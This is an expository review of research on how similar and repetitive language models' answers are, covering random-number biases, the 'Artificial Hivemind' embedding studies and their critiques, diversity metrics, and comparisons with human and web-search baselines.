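In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random or favourite numbers, letters, colours, animals and cities in four languages, with reasoning off. In the median case, a model gave its most frequent answer 71% of the time. But that answer often differed between models. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5's most frequent answer was 47 and Llama 3.3's was 53.

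Bruckner compared sets of answers on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. The median distance was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models. This difference is large enough to help check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. Agreement between models may be higher in the census partly because its categories have standard examples, which random numbers lack, and partly because reasoning was left on by default.

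Jang and colleagues, whose coin-flip test GPT-4o failed, also asked the model in 200 separate calls to pick a number from 1 to 5, with each equally likely. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. GPT-4o gave the same number in 94% of calls, when each number should have appeared in 20%, an error of 0.74. When asked for a list of 20 such numbers in one reply, it made no error. Five newer models showed the same contrast.

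| Model | Favourite from 1 to 100 | Error on 1 to 5, one number per call | Error on 1 to 5, 20 numbers per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 (78%) | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (89%) | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 (33%) | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The lists are suspiciously even. A perfect random generator would still show an error of about 0.06 after 200 draws, because chance rarely produces exactly equal counts. GPT-4o's lists also came out in nearly the same order each time. The model was composing a balanced list, which is closer to describing the distribution than to sampling from it. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), which tested 11 models on 15 distributions, also argues that samples from a single reply cannot show whether a model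 can make independent draws.

Banning the most common answer did not help much. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Giving it a procedure for randomising its answers also failed. To get 70% A and 30% B, they told it to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. Its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

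The fault is in the model's probabilities before any answer is drawn. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) demonstrated this in *Sample What You Say* with a small Qwen model and a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Changing the temperature cannot correct this, because a higher temperature pushes the probability towards 50% and a lower one makes heads even more likely. On kinds of distribution that the model had not been trained to sample from, choosing the best temperature for each target removed only 19% of the error.

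Training removed 36%. Arabi and colleagues drew answers to a prompt in batches of 64 and rewarded each answer according to how far its share of the other 63 fell below the target. This taught the model to give underused answers more often and overused ones less often.

Their results also limit the claim that models can describe distributions they cannot sample from. The small model usually named the right type of distribution and its parameters, but when it wrote out the probability of each outcome, the median error was 0.71. Jang and colleagues' artificial targets were easier to describe because the prompt already contained the percentages.

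Opinion surveys are a harder test, since the model's answers have to match how people actually responded. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 different people, each described by six traits such as age and party. The combined answers had an average error of 0.46 against the real survey. Asking the model to estimate the distribution of answers directly worked better, with an error of 0.22. In a separate check with 50 repeated calls, 57 of 100 person-question pairs got the same answer every time. A six-trait description fits many people who would disagree with one another, though any one of them might well be that consistent.

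### What one word cannot show

One-word answers show which example a model chooses, but not its tone, how it structures replies or how it behaves over a long conversation. The census is also entirely in English, so the most common answers may differ in other languages. Nor can it be used to identify generic answers, because "baobab" suits the person asking for a tree no better than "oak" does.

Exact matching treats all different words as equally different, so "pine" is as far from "fir" as it is from "baobab". This is tolerable for single words, but it makes exact matching useless for longer replies. Two models could give a grieving father the same advice in the same order, and one changed word would make their replies count as different. Measures that compare whole texts can be skewed by length and formatting. When Parikh piloted one based on embedding similarity, Ernie 4.5 looked like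 the clearest outlier because of its wordiness and formatting, yet its one-word answers were more conventional than those of most models.

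## Measuring similarity between longer answers

Two long answers almost never match word for word, so researchers usually compare them with embeddings. A text-encoding model turns each answer into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers, often about a thousand). Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors can serve as a similarity score. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated texts.

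The best-known evidence that models give similar long answers comes from embeddings, and it led Jiang and colleagues to name the effect the "Artificial Hivemind". In a re-analysis published in September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the answers score as similar, but object mainly that two answers to the same question are bound to score as fairly similar, whoever writes them.

### Mean pairwise cosine

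For n answers with vectors z₁ to zₙ, the usual summary is the average cosine over all pairs:

mean pairwise cosine = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Suppose three answers have the two-number vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosines between the three pairs are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.96, and their mean is 0.79. Researchers measure within-model repetition by averaging the cosines over all pairs of answers from one model, so 50 answers give 1,225 pairs. To measure between-model homogeneity, they average over pairs with one answer from each of two models, so 50 answers per model give 2,500 pairs.

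Very different sets of answers can have the same mean pairwise cosine. In an invented example, 50 answers all reword one idea, and every pair has a cosine of 0.80. In a second set, 40 answers share one idea and have a cosine of 0.85 with one another, while the other ten each express a different idea and have a cosine of 0.72 with every other answer. This set contains eleven ideas, but its mean is also 0.80.

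### The Artificial Hivemind experiments

Jiang and colleagues wanted questions that people really ask, so they took short English requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and used GPT-4o to pick out those with many acceptable answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 queries and includes human ratings of some answers. They ran the generation experiments on 100 of the queries.

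Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1 with top-p sampling at 0.9, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small then converted the answers to vectors.

In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same query had a mean pairwise cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity of 0.805 within a model when they asked 15 models, most of them more recent, for metaphors on twelve topics.

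Jiang and colleagues also tested whether answers from different models were hard to tell apart. For each query, they pooled the answers of 25 models, took the 50 that were most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. If each model gave its own distinct kind of answer, all 50 would come from one model. On average they came from about 8 models, and for some queries from more than 10.

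Whether 8 is a lot is hard to judge without a proper baseline, which would be the count for 25 writers who really do differ. Neither team has one. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool of 1,250 would come from about 22 of the 25 models, because the chance of missing any particular model is about 12.5%. That figure, from Schaeffer and colleagues, is only a rough guide, since the 50 most similar answers are not a random draw, but 8 is closer to 1 than to 22.

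### Choosing a baseline

Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for pairs of answers to different prompts, which were around 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with the original answers from 43 models, which the Hivemind team shared, and found a median of 0.11. A cosine of 0.8 is higher than the scores of 99.95% of such pairs. But one of these pairs might be a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, so any two people who answered the same prompt would easily score above that baseline.

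A more demanding baseline uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one metaphor likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways. For 50 prompts, they clustered the answers' embeddings and kept pairs from different clusters. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and assign each answer to one core idea, without using embeddings.

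| Pairs compared | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | above 0.8 | 61% |

Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but not all of it. The original pairs pass 0.8 about twice as often as pairs from different clusters and three times as often as pairs with different labelled ideas.

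The size of this remainder is uncertain. The 61% comes from a run with min-p, a sampling method intended to add variety, and the figure for ordinary sampling was at least as high. The 61% also describes repeated answers from one model, while the different-idea pairs come from many models, so part of the difference may be each model's own style. But all the baseline answers came from models, and if models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, the baseline is too high and the remainder too small.

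A single threshold also does not suit every prompt. The typical cosine between answers in different clusters ranged from 0.26 for one prompt to 0.90 for another. It exceeded 0.8 for 11 of the 50 prompts, so a score of 0.8 on those prompts does not indicate convergence.

Answers that people wrote to the same prompts would be the most direct baseline. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took such answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of chats by volunteers. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, and generated 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models with downloadable weights. With the same encoder that the Hivemind team used, the average cosine similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people.

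The fairest of these comparisons is between answers from different models and answers from different people, since resampling one model compares one author with several. The models' answers were more alike than the people's by 0.093, and the difference held in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. Models' answers therefore converge somewhat beyond what the prompt causes, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

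A third kind of baseline uses prompts that are similar but not identical. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, applied it to 51,240 stories, one from each of five models for each of 10,248 prompts. This study did not use embeddings to compare the stories. It used 213 coded features, such as whether events appear in chronological order, and measured how far two stories differ on them. An index then compares two distances:

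index = (distance for similar prompts − distance for the same prompt) / distance for similar prompts

If stories by two models differ by 0.50 on average when the prompts are only similar and by 0.30 when the prompt is the same, the index is 0.40, because 0.30 is 40% less than 0.50. The measured index was 0.41, so stories from the same prompt differed 41% less on average than stories from similar prompts.

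This is limited evidence about models, because a story prompt can fix the characters, the conflict and the point of view. Two human writers would also produce more similar stories from one prompt than from two different prompts. Sedaghat Payam tried to correct for this by leaving out the features most related to each prompt, and the index changed only slightly, to 0.406. But this removed only about 2 of the 213 features per prompt, and the automatic method for choosing them was right only 62% of the time in borderline cases. The human stories in the corpus could not serve as independent answers to the same prompts, because the prompts were derived from them.

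### Similar vectors and different ideas

A higher cosine is only a modestly reliable sign of more similar ideas, but all the embedding results rely on it. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that shared a labelled idea with pairs that did not. For the median prompt, the pair that shared an idea had the higher cosine 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Similar wording is an unreliable sign that two product or design ideas work the same way. In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected ideas for washing clothes with less water. One idea uses pressurised carbon dioxide and another uses water close to its critical point. Experts see the same mechanism in both, cleaning with a pressurised fluid, but the descriptions share few words. Two other ideas use microbubbles. In one, the bubbles stick to dirt and float it away, while in the other, ultrasound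 shakes the bubbles so that they knock the dirt loose. These descriptions look alike although the mechanisms differ.

To measure structural similarity, Yang and colleagues had a language model split each idea into core and supporting parts, and describe the purpose, mechanism and implementation of each part. They then compared the parts separately, giving more weight to core parts and mechanisms. The scores agreed with 12 experts' judgements of structural similarity 31% better than the best embedding method did. The approach suits inventions better than poems, where it is less clear what a mechanism would be.

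Mathematics has the same problem. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examines whether diversity measures detect different approaches to a problem. It reports that cosine distance did not reliably capture differences in approach beyond coarse surface ones, using four different encoders, two of them built for computer code. A better encoder of the same kind is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

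### Two clusters or one river

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues took 50 answers from each of 25 models, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions to plot them, and reported "just two primary clusters". Time is a river in the larger cluster and a weaver in the smaller one.

Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this description. When they plotted 750 metaphors for time from their own 15 models, they saw about six groups. The plot's two dimensions captured only about a third of the variation, so a plot of this kind can make answers look simpler than they are.

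The number of clusters found in the full embeddings depends too heavily on the method to settle the question. Three algorithms found 42, 5 and 4 clusters in the answers from the original team's 43 models. On random subsets of 15 models, the first algorithm still found at least 16, but the other two found between one and three. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to coarser geometry in the older answers, but their argument then depends mostly on the content of the answers.

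For that, they had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compares time to.

| Time is compared to | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns can add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors. The original answers come from the 43 shared models, not the 25 used for the plot. As a check, a second instance of Claude Fable 5 labelled 100 answers from each set without seeing the first labels. The main metaphor it identified was among those already recorded for all 100 answers in one set and 96 in the other. Two copies of one model could make the same mistakes, but a metaphor such as a river is easy to identify.

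The labels show that "two clusters" was wrong and that the answers were more concentrated than it implies. Weaving was not even the second most common comparison in the original answers. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the many rarer metaphors matter for the remedy, because a model that already produces them can be prompted to do so more often.

However, much of that variety comes from a few models that reply with a list. In the new data, 132 answers listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in these lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river and 5.2% used a pickpocket, the second most common choice.

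Time is also a favourable example for the Hivemind claim. Schaeffer and colleagues chose eleven other topics before collecting any data, and of the twelve, time had the highest within-model similarity (0.854) and food the lowest (0.741). People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without metaphors that people wrote for the same prompt, nobody can tell whether models use this one more often than people do.

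Jiang and colleagues posted a second version of their paper on 6 October 2026. They still report a pronounced Hivemind effect and a secondary cluster around "time is a weaver". In the limitations section, they acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify, and that embedding similarity may miss some of the creative variation in the answers.

### Effective number, Rao's entropy and effective rank

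Several measures of variety avoid having to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins, or at least reduce the damage from a bad choice. The effective number takes the shares of the different ideas and gives the number of equally common ideas that would be as varied:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If 80% of answers use one metaphor and 10% use each of two others, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.639, and the effective number of metaphors is exp(0.639), or about 1.9. If two metaphors each appear in 50% of answers, the entropy is ln 2 and the effective number is exactly 2. The effective numbers are nearly the same, although one metaphor dominates in the first case and two are equally common in the second.

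Among the answers about time that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the effective number was 1.86. On its own, that effective number could be taken as confirmation of two clusters, so the share of the most common answer should always be reported with it.

Rao's quadratic entropy also takes account of how different the ideas are. It is the average difference between two answers drawn at random:

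Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the difference between ideas i and j, which embedding studies calculate as 1 minus the cosine. The table shows both measures for the two cases above, assuming that answers with the same idea are identical and answers with different ideas have a cosine of 0.7.

| Shares of the ideas | Largest share | Effective number | Rao's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 80% | 1.89 | 0.10 |
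| 50%, 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.15 |

Rao's entropy distinguishes the cases, but it combines the number of ideas and the distance between them into a single value. If the two equally common ideas had a cosine similarity of 0.8, their entropy would also be 0.10.

With embeddings, no labels are necessary. Each answer counts as its own idea with a share of 1/n, and Q becomes another way of writing the mean pairwise cosine, which equals 1 − Q × n/(n − 1). It therefore inherits the weaknesses of cosine similarity. Its advantage is that it divides exactly into two parts when each model gives the same number of answers:

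Q for all answers = average Q within each model + spread between the models' average vectors

For metaphors on twelve topics, Schaeffer and colleagues found a Q of 0.341 across all answers and 0.191 within models, which leaves 0.150 between models. More than half the variety was therefore within individual models. In a Hivemind, variety would have to be low both within and between models.

Effective rank measures how many directions the answers spread out in. The calculation finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary, takes each direction's share of the total variance, and applies the formula for the effective number to those shares. If three directions hold 80%, 10% and 10% of the variance, the effective rank is about 1.9. It does not depend on how far the answers spread, so it would stay the same if every vector moved halfway towards the average.

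As a result, these measures can give contradictory results for the same answers. Within models, metaphors for time were the least varied of the twelve topics by Rao's entropy, but the second most varied by effective rank. The answers stay close to the image of time as a river, but differ slightly in many directions. Those differences may only be in wording, so a high effective rank is weak evidence of different ideas.

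### More varied text without clearly more ideas

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether changing the sampling method would help. With min-p, 81% of pairs still had a cosine above 0.7, and they concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level", though they did not test any change to training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence that other methods, or changes to prompts, would fail. They had also re-examined the human evaluations published by the developers of min-p and found no sign that it increases diversity.

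In the re-analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues then tried an easy alternative, rewording the prompt. The plain version was "Write a metaphor about" followed by the topic. Five others added instructions, such as to write a creative metaphor or to draw one from an unexpected domain. One of these told the model to think of the metaphor that most language models would produce and then choose something else. The most effective version told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The researchers gave all six versions to 15 models for twelve topics and collected 50 answers for each combination.

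| Measure | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rao's entropy, all answers | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Effective rank, one model's answers | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all answers | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |
| Share of the most common idea | 48% | 34% |

Longer answers do not explain the gains in the first three rows, since the poet prompt produced answers about 26% shorter than the plain prompt did. The rise in the number of ideas could easily be due to chance, as the smallest p-value for any of the idea counts was 0.39.

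The idea count was poorly suited to detecting an increase, though. Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 answers at a time, and an idea counted only if at least ten of them shared it, so the count could never exceed ten and missed rarer metaphors. The share of answers that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the two rewordings tested this way. Those answers may contain many rare metaphors, which is what the prompts asked for, or they may just be hard to classify. The last row of the table covers only the answers that did fit a counted idea, and among those the most common metaphor's share fell.

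Rewording the prompt made each model's answers more varied but did less to reduce agreement between models, which stayed centred on much the same region. Schaeffer and colleagues applied Rao's entropy to the models' average directions and found that four of the five rewordings brought the averages slightly closer together, while the fifth moved them apart by only 4%. The effective rank of the averages did rise, from 6.5 to 8.1 with the poet prompt.

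So prompting clearly changes the scores that the Hivemind claim relies on, which is enough to reject the view that only retraining could. The test did not measure quality, so we don't yet know whether prompting gives users better or more original metaphors. Jiang and colleagues asked for a remedy that needs no effort from users, and a provider could meet that condition by adding such instructions automatically. Their plans for further work include new sampling methods as well as training that rewards variety.

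### Controls for a similarity study

The most important control is a set of human answers to the same prompts, but these are getting harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small pilot with paid participants on three prompts because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Older collections avoid this problem but tend to have few answers per prompt. With three human answers per prompt, as in the study by Davey and colleagues, the average over hundreds of prompts is usable, but the figure for any one prompt is not.

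Comparisons should also stay within one prompt or scenario, so that differences between topics do not count as variety. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compares each metaphor, whether by a person or a model, with the average vector of all the others that the same group wrote for the same scenario. The average leaves out the metaphor itself, which would otherwise look more typical than it is.

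Similarity measurements should also be checked for the effect of length. In the OpenAssistant data, models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and people's averaged 585. Davey and colleagues cut answers to at most 500 characters and measured again. With one encoder, the gap between a single model and different people fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the cut shortened 80% of the models' answers and only 38% of the human ones. The test therefore mostly compared the openings of long answers with complete short ones, and models may well be more uniform in their openings. A better test would be to ask the models for answers of human length.

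A result should not depend on one encoder either. The human answers in that study had an average cosine of 0.657 with OpenAI's encoder and 0.727 with BGE-M3, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 would be above the human average for one and below it for the other. Davey and colleagues used three encoders and a fourth measure that needs no encoder, the share of four-character sequences that two answers have in common. Answers from a single model were more alike than answers from different people on all four measures, in all 13 languages. The languages with the largest gaps differed from measure to measure, so the ranking of languages is much less secure than the gap itself. Davey and colleagues checked the similarity between different models with only one encoder.

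Low similarity can be a sign that a model has failed, so researchers need to check that answers make sense before counting them as different. Davey and colleagues read the output of the smallest models in the study, which had appeared highly varied in Japanese and Basque, and found incoherent strings of characters. Only eight of the 253 pairs of models were less alike than people were, and all eight included one of these very small models.

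Statistical tests have to account for how little independent evidence there is. Fifty answers to one prompt make 1,225 pairs, but the pairs share answers, so treating them as separate observations would make almost any difference look significant. Davey and colleagues instead compared one figure for models with one for people on each prompt. The choice of prompts matters for the same reason, as the metaphors for time show. Fixing the prompts in advance prevents researchers from picking the most uniform one as their example.

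Finally, the similarity score needs to be checked against human judgements of whether two answers express the same idea. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, a 2021 comparison found that embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of diversity in content but did worse than human raters. A newer classifier, trained on people's judgements of which answers are equivalent, ranked an equivalent pair above a non-equivalent one 81% of the time. Nobody has yet checked current encoders against human judgements across a large set of real requests, with a threshold set for each kind of prompt.

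## How models compare with people, web search and earlier models

How varied models' answers look depends on what researchers compare them with, and *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers for comparison. Models' answers look less varied than teachers' answers and Google's results. Compared with answers from models of a few years ago, they look less varied by one measure and more varied by another.

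### Teachers and models

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with people at writing mathematics practice problems and commenting on students' essays. The human work consisted of 1,477 problems from a US school curriculum and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers.

They measured repeated wording with Self-BLEU. BLEU is a score from research on machine translation that compares a translation with a reference by counting the word sequences they share. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, adapted it to measure variety. They scored each text in a set against the others and took the average, so a higher Self-BLEU means more repetition. Tan and colleagues count sequences of up to three words. For two texts of the same length, the score is

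BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)^(1/3)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of one text's single words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences that also occur in the other. "Find the area of the circle" shares five of its six words, four of its five pairs and three of its four triples with "Find the area of the square", so the score is 0.79. "How much space does the square cover?" is the same problem as "Find the area of the square", but their score is close to zero because they share no three-word sequence.

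Self-BLEU values from different papers are not comparable. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports finding no standard implementation and very large differences between the versions in use. The original code may have compared each text with itself, which would raise scores.

In the teaching study, the human problems had a Self-BLEU score of 0.394 and the models' problems scored 0.683 to 0.931, which is 73 to 136% higher. Part of this gap came from names and numbers, which people varied more. When Tan and colleagues replaced these with tags such as "whole number", the human score rose to 0.602 and the models' scores to between 0.754 and 0.939, or 25 to 56% higher than the human score. The percentages overstate the drop because Self-BLEU cannot exceed 1, so the models could score at most 154% above the human score before the replacement and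 66% above it afterward. In points, the average gap shrank by about 40%, from 0.43 to 0.26.

For the essay comments, the models' scores were 45 to 98% higher than the teachers'. Replacing quotations and suggested wording with tags widened that gap, so quoting the essays accounted for more of the apparent variety in the models' comments than in the teachers'.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 label what each problem or comment asked the student to do. Its labels matched human ones for 88% of a sample of problems and at least 92% of a sample of comments. The forms that people used most became more common still:

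| What the student gets | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Problem: compute an answer | 49% | 81% |
| Comment: asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Comment: asks for more text | 18% | 28% |
| Comment: supplies the correction | 25% | 56% |
| Comment: gives a command | 47% | 73% |

A comment can have several labels, so the last four rows overlap. Forms that were already rare became less common. Two types of problem, those that ask students to find the mistake in someone's reasoning and those that ask them to match an equation to its graph, each made up less than 1% of the models' output. Comments that ask a writer to connect ideas or judge their own work also became less common.

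Asking models for variety improved their similarity scores more than it improved the problems' usefulness for teaching. Tan and colleagues tried two prompts that requested 20 responses at once. With either prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems had an average embedding similarity of 0.342, slightly below the 0.347 for problems written by people. But the average share of computation problems across the models fell only from 81% to 64%, and the rarest forms became barely more common. Gemini's own mix may have been better than that average.

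Fine-tuning two small models on teachers' comments had nearly the opposite effect. The models asked questions more often than the teachers did, but they repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often and used stock lines such as "Why is this relevant?"

Part of the gap in mathematics probably comes from the setup. The curriculum writers wrote for particular lessons and presumably knew which problems they already had. With the ordinary prompt, a model wrote each problem separately from one description of a whole unit. The prompts that ask for 20 responses reduce this disadvantage and cut Self-BLEU by about a third for GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The essay comments are a fairer test in this respect because models and teachers responded to the same essays, but that test compares 61 authors with one model at a time.

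### How much of the human range models reach

In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) developed a measure that, unlike similarity scores, identifies which human answers are missing from a model's output. They split a collection of human answers into two equal halves and convert them to embeddings. They use the first half to calculate a radius, which is the median distance from an answer to its fifteenth-nearest neighbour. A model reaches a human answer if at least one of the model's answers lies within that radius of it.

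coverage = human answers that the model reaches / all human answers in the first half

Repeating the calculation with the second half of the human answers in place of the model's answers gives the coverage that an equally large group of people would achieve.

In one example, people suggest four uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model's answers are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Lassoing cattle matches both of the human lassoing answers, so the model's coverage is three of the four human answers, or 75%. Two of the model's three answers fall within the human range.

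Yang, Wenger and So tested five models with downloadable weights, all fairly small, on three tasks. These are the averages at temperature 1:

| Task | Coverage by models | Coverage by other people | Models' answers within the human range | Other people's answers within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 49.5% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Ten unrelated words | 55.2% | 89.4% | 96.9% | 93.0% |
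| Harry Potter fan fiction | 53.4% | 88.5% | 95.9% | 89.9% |

The models stayed within the human range slightly more reliably than people did, but covered only about 60% as much of it as people did. At temperature 0.3, coverage was lower on every task.

The shortfall was greatest for unusual answers. When listing uses for a rope, the best model covered 70% as many human answers as other people did, but only 41% as many among the most unusual 30%. For lists of unrelated words, the figures were 75% and 24%. Pooling the answers from every model at both temperatures reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it. The pool contained ten times as many answers as the human group gave, but covered only 79 to 89% as many human answers as that group did.

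The gap depends on the radius. Averaged over all models and temperatures, coverage of rope uses was about a fifth of the human level with a strict radius and three quarters with a loose one. The models' coverage was below the human level at every radius tested, and also with two other encoders.

How closely a "reached" answer resembles one the model produced depends on the task. Two people and two model judges rated 600 pairs of nearest neighbours. For rope uses, they called 77% of the pairs within the radius clearly similar, compared with 23% of the pairs outside it. For fan fiction, only 32% of the pairs within the radius had clearly similar events, so a model can be counted as reaching a story without having produced its plot.

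In the fan fiction, 89% of the human passages that Qwen2.5-7B reached named a Harry Potter character, compared with 60% of those it missed. The missed passages more often included characters from elsewhere and used more sentence fragments. Some of this difference may arise because the human authors were writing for a fan community and had never seen the model's prompt. None of the models was a leading one, so current assistants may reach more of the passages.

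### Web search

For factual questions, chatbots can be compared with the web search they replace. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, from K-pop to nuclear weapons. They used 200 prompt templates for each topic, such as a request for an essay, and compared the answers with up to 40 pages from Google.

To measure variety, the researchers first had a language model split every answer into single claims, about 70 million in total. A second program grouped two claims together if each implied the other. Embeddings alone would not be precise enough, because "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" in it have a cosine similarity of 0.94. They then calculated the effective number of claims. A score of 1,000 means the answers were as varied as a set of 1,000 equally common claims.

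Comparing equal numbers of claims would favour repetitive models. A sample of 1,000 claims might include nearly everything that a repetitive model has to offer on a topic, but only a small part of what a varied one does. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was:

completeness ≈ 1 − f₁ / n

Here n is the number of claims in the sample and f₁ is the number that appear only once. If 200 of 1,000 claims appear once, the sample is about 80% complete, meaning the next claim has roughly a 20% chance of being new. (The full formula has a small correction based on claims that appear twice.) The researchers then trimmed the models' samples on each topic to the same completeness.

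Google's pages scored 3,110 on average, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621. A typical model scored about 940 when answering from memory and about 1,600 when given passages from search results with the question. Google's pages were 18.7% more varied than GPT-5's answers and more than three times as varied as a typical model's answers from memory. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7%.

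The true gap is probably larger, because the search results were a much less complete sample than the models' answers. But this compares one model with up to 40 web pages, and someone who reads only the first result will see far fewer than 3,110 claims. The finding is about the range of information that many people would collectively see if they all used search, or all used the same model.

Larger models gave less varied answers. Medium-sized models scored about 910 when answering from memory. Small models scored about 219 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more, which narrows what they write about a topic. Small models may instead score higher because they make more mistakes. The count includes false claims, so a model that invents a different date each time would score higher than one that always gives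 the right date.

### Earlier models

By the same count, answers generally became more varied from one release to the next in every model family except Qwen. The largest increases came with Google's Gemma 3 and with GPT-5, which scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o.

A study of creative answers suggests the opposite. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model suggested unusual uses for ten everyday objects and answered each of the 100 open-ended queries from the Hivemind experiments once. The researchers sorted the models into nine release periods and, within each period, measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between answers to the same prompt by models from different providers.

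The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last for the everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the open-ended queries. To check that the trend did not depend on a few models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

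The direction of the change is therefore fairly secure for these prompts and models, but it has several possible explanations. The early periods contain few models, and more providers joined later. If the added models resemble established ones, perhaps because they were trained on those models' output, the average distance falls even if no existing provider's answers have changed. The study also embedded each list of uses as a single text and did not control for length, so lists that became more alike only in format could score as more alike in content. The drop for the open-ended queries is small enough that such effects could matter a lot.

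Model releases also differ in training data, size and method, so comparing a model with an earlier stage of its own training is more controlled. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared post-trained models with their base models to find out which solutions to climate change the post-trained models mention more or less often. They call this baseline conservative because a base model has already compressed human writing and so probably understates the variety that people would show. But base models also produce off-topic text, which can make them look more varied than they are, so they extracted only the relevant key terms before measuring variety.

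### How both trends can hold

Patel and colleagues compared creative answers between models, while Wright and colleagues measured the range of factual claims within each model. Similarity between models and range within each model can increase together. Suppose that in 2023 two models can each give ten facts about the Berlin Wall, with no overlap, and that by 2026 both give the same thirty. Someone who uses one model now gets three times as many facts, but consulting the other model adds none.

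The measures also differ in what they capture, since two essays about the Berlin Wall can have similar embeddings even if one contains many facts that the other lacks. Wright and colleagues showed this by rescoring the answers in their own data with mean pairwise cosine, using the encoder that Patel and colleagues used. The differences by model size disappeared, and so did most of the improvement over time, with GPT-5 among the few exceptions.

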